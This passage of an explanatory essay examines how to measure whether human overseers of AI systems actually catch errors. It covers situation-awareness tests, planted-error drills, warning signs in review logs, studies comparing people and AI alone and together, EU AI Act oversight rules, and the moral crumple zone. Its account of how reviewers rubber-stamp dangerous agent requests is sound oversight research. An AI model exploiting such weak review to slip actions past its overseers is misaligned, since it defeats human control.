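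| Question | Truth | Coordinator | Drone | Shared and correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many people are in group B? | 2 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| When is the boat due? | 15:10 | 14:50 | 14:50 | No, both wrong |
| Is another drone available? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Where does the raft go if nobody answers? | B | A | B | No |

The coordinator and the drone each got two of the four answers right, so their average score is 50%. They gave the same answer twice, but only one of those shared answers was correct, so their shared awareness is 25%. The boat is the most dangerous row in the table because they agree on a wrong answer, and so neither has a reason to question it.

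Some studies use the average anyway. *Multiteam Systems Handling Time-Sensitive Targets*, a study of military targeting teams, calculated shared awareness as the mean of members' individual scores. The mean is 50% here, and it would still be 50% if the coordinator and the drone had each known two things that the other didn't.

### What the method misses

Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, combined 14 reviews covering at least 477 studies and found 38 tools for measuring awareness, most with little evidence behind them. SAGAT had the most evidence that it measures what it should. Moens and colleagues cautiously recommend it as current best practice but report concerns about its practicality.

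The main difficulty with freezing a task to question the operator is that researchers can do it in a simulator but not on a motorway, as *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* points out. An alternative called SPAM questions operators while they work, which avoids the freeze but adds to their workload. Both methods can also change what they measure, since asking a coordinator about a boat prompts them to watch it.

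Instead, trained observers can score what people do, as in some of the hospital studies that *Shared Situational Awareness within the Hospital Emergency Context* reviews. This doesn't interrupt anyone, but an observer can't detect a mistaken belief until someone acts on it or says it aloud.

### Planting errors

An operator could answer every SAGAT question correctly and still approve a bad request. A more direct test is to plant known errors among the real requests and count how many the operator stops. Airports have done this for years with software that adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags and then notifies the screener that the weapon was not real.

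A planted error has to be harmless if the operator approves it, so the system must block the action whatever the answer. Planted errors should also resemble the machine's real mistakes. Blatant ones will make the operator's judgement look better than it is, although most of the paid testers in Anthropic's study missed even a blatant error.

Suppose an operator catches 14 out of 20 planted errors, or 70%. The operator may have been lucky or unlucky with those 20, so the true catch rate could be quite different. A common way to calculate the plausible range is the Wilson interval:

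(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.7), n is the number of planted errors (20), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from 48% to 85%, so the operator may be missing anywhere from about half of all errors to about one in seven. A colleague who caught 17 would have an interval of 64% to 95%, which overlaps the first so much that the test can't show who is better. If the operator caught 140 out of 200, the interval would narrow to between 63% and 76%.

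A small test can still be enough to answer a crude question. In the earlier example, asking a reviewer was worthwhile if they caught more than 25% of errors, and 14 out of 20 is well above that.

Larger tests take a long time. If one request in 100 is a planted error and the operator answers 50 requests a day, it takes 40 working days to test the operator on 20 errors, and by then the operator may have improved or grown careless. Planting errors more often would speed this up, but people look harder when they find errors often, so the test would overestimate how well they do in ordinary work. Pooling the results of a whole team gives a useful figure sooner, but we learn little about any one member from it.

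The organisation also has to count how often operators refuse sound requests, because someone who refused seven out of ten requests at random, without reading them, would catch about 14 of the 20 planted errors.

### Signs in the records

Between tests, ordinary records can show that something may be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, reviews that take no longer when the agent's work gets more complex, and operators who disagree with the agent less over time. The sign mentioned earlier, fewer requests for information when the stakes are high, might appear in the drone's log as a coordinator no longer opening the live pictures before answering.

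Each of these signs has an innocent explanation. Reviews get faster as people learn the job, and refusals fall when the agent improves. Very short reviews are harder to explain innocently. At 240 words a minute, a 600-word request takes two and a half minutes to read, so somebody who approves it in four seconds has had time to read about 16 words. The other signs are more useful for deciding when to test reviewers with planted errors than for judging them.

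Besides being workplace surveillance, these measures are subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops working well once people aim for it. Operators who know the system times them can wait before they click. They may also learn to recognise planted errors by their style and warn each other, so that their scores rise while real errors still get through.

An organisation can reduce these problems by copying planted errors from real past mistakes, and by telling staff that some requests are tests without saying which. It could use the results to schedule breaks and training, but not in pay reviews. A poor score may also reflect the job more than the person. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing targets that reward speed over scrutiny, and not giving the reviewer's role to anyone who benefits when the agent's work is approved.

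### Person and machine against each alone

A high catch rate doesn't prove that the operator is worth having, because the machine might do better alone, and a person might do better without the machine. The test that matters compares the two together with each one separately, on the same cases. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment that did this with the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for each task:

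| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |

On hotel reviews, people did much better with the AI's help, but they overruled it in the wrong places, so together they were less accurate than the AI alone. On birds, people and the AI together were more accurate than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

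In October 2026 the same three researchers published a much larger analysis, this time of generative AI, which produces text, images or code (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and combined 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations (95% interval 0.45 to 0.61). If scores follow a bell curve, this moves an average person to about the 70th percentile. But in studies that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35 standard deviations (0.18 to 0.52).

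The clearest estimate for decisions comes from the 2024 analysis of the 106 experiments mentioned earlier, which mostly used older kinds of AI. When people chose between set options, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.27 standard deviations (0.10 to 0.44). Across all tasks, the two together did better than either alone by 0.46 when the person was stronger, and worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. In the 2026 data, AI alone clearly outperformed people alone on decision tasks.

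*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023, which gave some reason to hope that the loss was disappearing. The 2026 analysis, which draws on almost entirely different and newer studies, found a loss again. However, only 54 of its experiments tested the AI alone, leaving out eight unusual ones cut the loss to 0.20, and the results varied enormously between experiments. The human checks on the AI agents' work covered only 30 papers at each stage.

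In most of these experiments, people saw every case, but a machine that escalates sends its operator only some of them, often those where its confidence is lowest. Suppose a machine is right 95% of the time overall, more often than its operator, but on the cases it refers it is right only 60% of the time and the operator would be right 80% of the time. An organisation should therefore compare the two on the referred cases.

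All three figures can come from ordinary work. The system logs its proposal, records the operator's answer before showing that proposal, and then records the final decision. Somebody later marks all three. Refusals are hard to mark, because when an operator stops an action, nobody finds out whether it would have done harm. A second reviewer can judge a sample of refusals without seeing the first answer.

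The operator should get the results too. Berger, Rieger and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* that human–AI combinations do better when people have the chance to learn. An operator who never hears how a decision turned out has little chance to learn.

For decisions that belong to a person by right, the question is whether the person's own view affects the outcome. One test is to randomly vary the machine's recommendation in an exercise and see whether people's answers simply follow it.

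### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The best-known law on the subject is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The Act doesn't apply to weapons, and it leaves cars and aircraft mainly to their own safety laws.

Article 14 requires the company that designs the system to build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The right-hand column below suggests ways to test each ability. The article doesn't require these tests.

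| What the overseer must be able to do | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong | Freeze an exercise and ask questions |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Plant wrong recommendations |
| Interpret the output correctly | Ask what a score such as "87%" means |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Check how often overseers do so, and whether it costs them anything |
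| Stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Run a timed drill |

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Governments can waive this rule for policing, border control and asylum where their law considers it disproportionate, although a wrong match in these areas can do great harm.

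According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the organisation that uses the system must also choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. Those logs could supply some of the records described above. If a company used an AI system to score its overseers' performance, that system would probably count as high-risk too, and would need its own overseer.

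None of this applies yet. The rules were due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, attributes it to delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

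The article's weak point is the word "effectively", because the text doesn't require anyone to measure the catch rate or meet a minimum. Telling overseers about automation bias is also much easier than protecting them from it, so a company could satisfy a lenient inspector with just a training slide and a stop button.

### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that called for human oversight of government software, such as tools that assess a defendant's risk of reoffending. These policies assume that officials can tell good recommendations from bad ones. Green reviewed the experiments and concluded that people mostly can't, since they defer to bad advice and, when they overrule the software, often do so in the wrong cases.

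Green's more serious charge is that an oversight rule makes a faulty system easier to adopt if it appears to protect people but doesn't. An agency can answer critics by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and the vendor can do the same when something goes wrong. Green would therefore require the agency, before using the software, to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit the plan for public review and approval.

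One reply is that poor oversight is a reason to improve it. Mitchell and colleagues cite Green's work, but they want to support overseers better through the breaks, training and friction described earlier, which are largely untested. In 2023 Johann Laux, a legal scholar, proposed that institutions should assume overseers are unreliable and plan for it, for example by making them justify decisions, limiting how long they serve and having several people decide together.

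Another reply is that oversight has purposes besides accuracy. It gives affected people someone to appeal to and lets someone switch the system off. This is a good argument for stop buttons and appeals. It is a weaker argument for having an official approve 200 recommendations a day, because a person can't hear an appeal properly without time to look at the case.

Green doesn't object to oversight that works, so in practice he and his critics differ over who has to prove that it works, and when. Asking for proof first has precedents, such as the European verdict on single-pilot cruising, which left it to manufacturers to show that the practice was safe. For many AI systems the proof would be easy to get, since a few hundred planted errors and a comparison on past cases would show whether the overseers do any good. An agency's refusal to run even these tests would be good evidence for Green's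 view.

### The moral crumple zone

Green's worry about accountability is similar to Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone, the operator who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the people inside, it protects the system and its makers. She developed the idea from accidents, including flight 447 and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where operators misread a stuck valve partly because a panel light showed only that the command to close it had been sent.

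Only the car's operator faced criminal charges over the Uber crash in Tempe. In March 2019 a county prosecutor in Arizona found no basis for charging the company, and in 2020 a grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, endangerment, in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of the victim's family within two weeks of the crash.

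The case fits Elish's idea only in part, since the operator could have braked if she had been watching the road. But besides the failings described earlier, Uber had cut its test crews from two people to one a few months before the crash. It was much easier to hold one person legally responsible for looking away than to hold a company responsible for a design that made looking away likely.

Test results could make such cases fairer. Suppose a company's own tests show that its trained reviewers approve 86% of planted dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, and one of them then approves a real one. That reviewer did what most of their colleagues would have done, and the company knew it. A reviewer who had caught 19 planted errors out of 20 but missed the real one while watching television would have a much weaker defence. To tell these cases apart, a court would need records of what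 the operator saw, how long they had to answer, and how many other requests were waiting. The company usually holds those records, so a rule requiring it to keep and disclose them protects the operator as well as the public.
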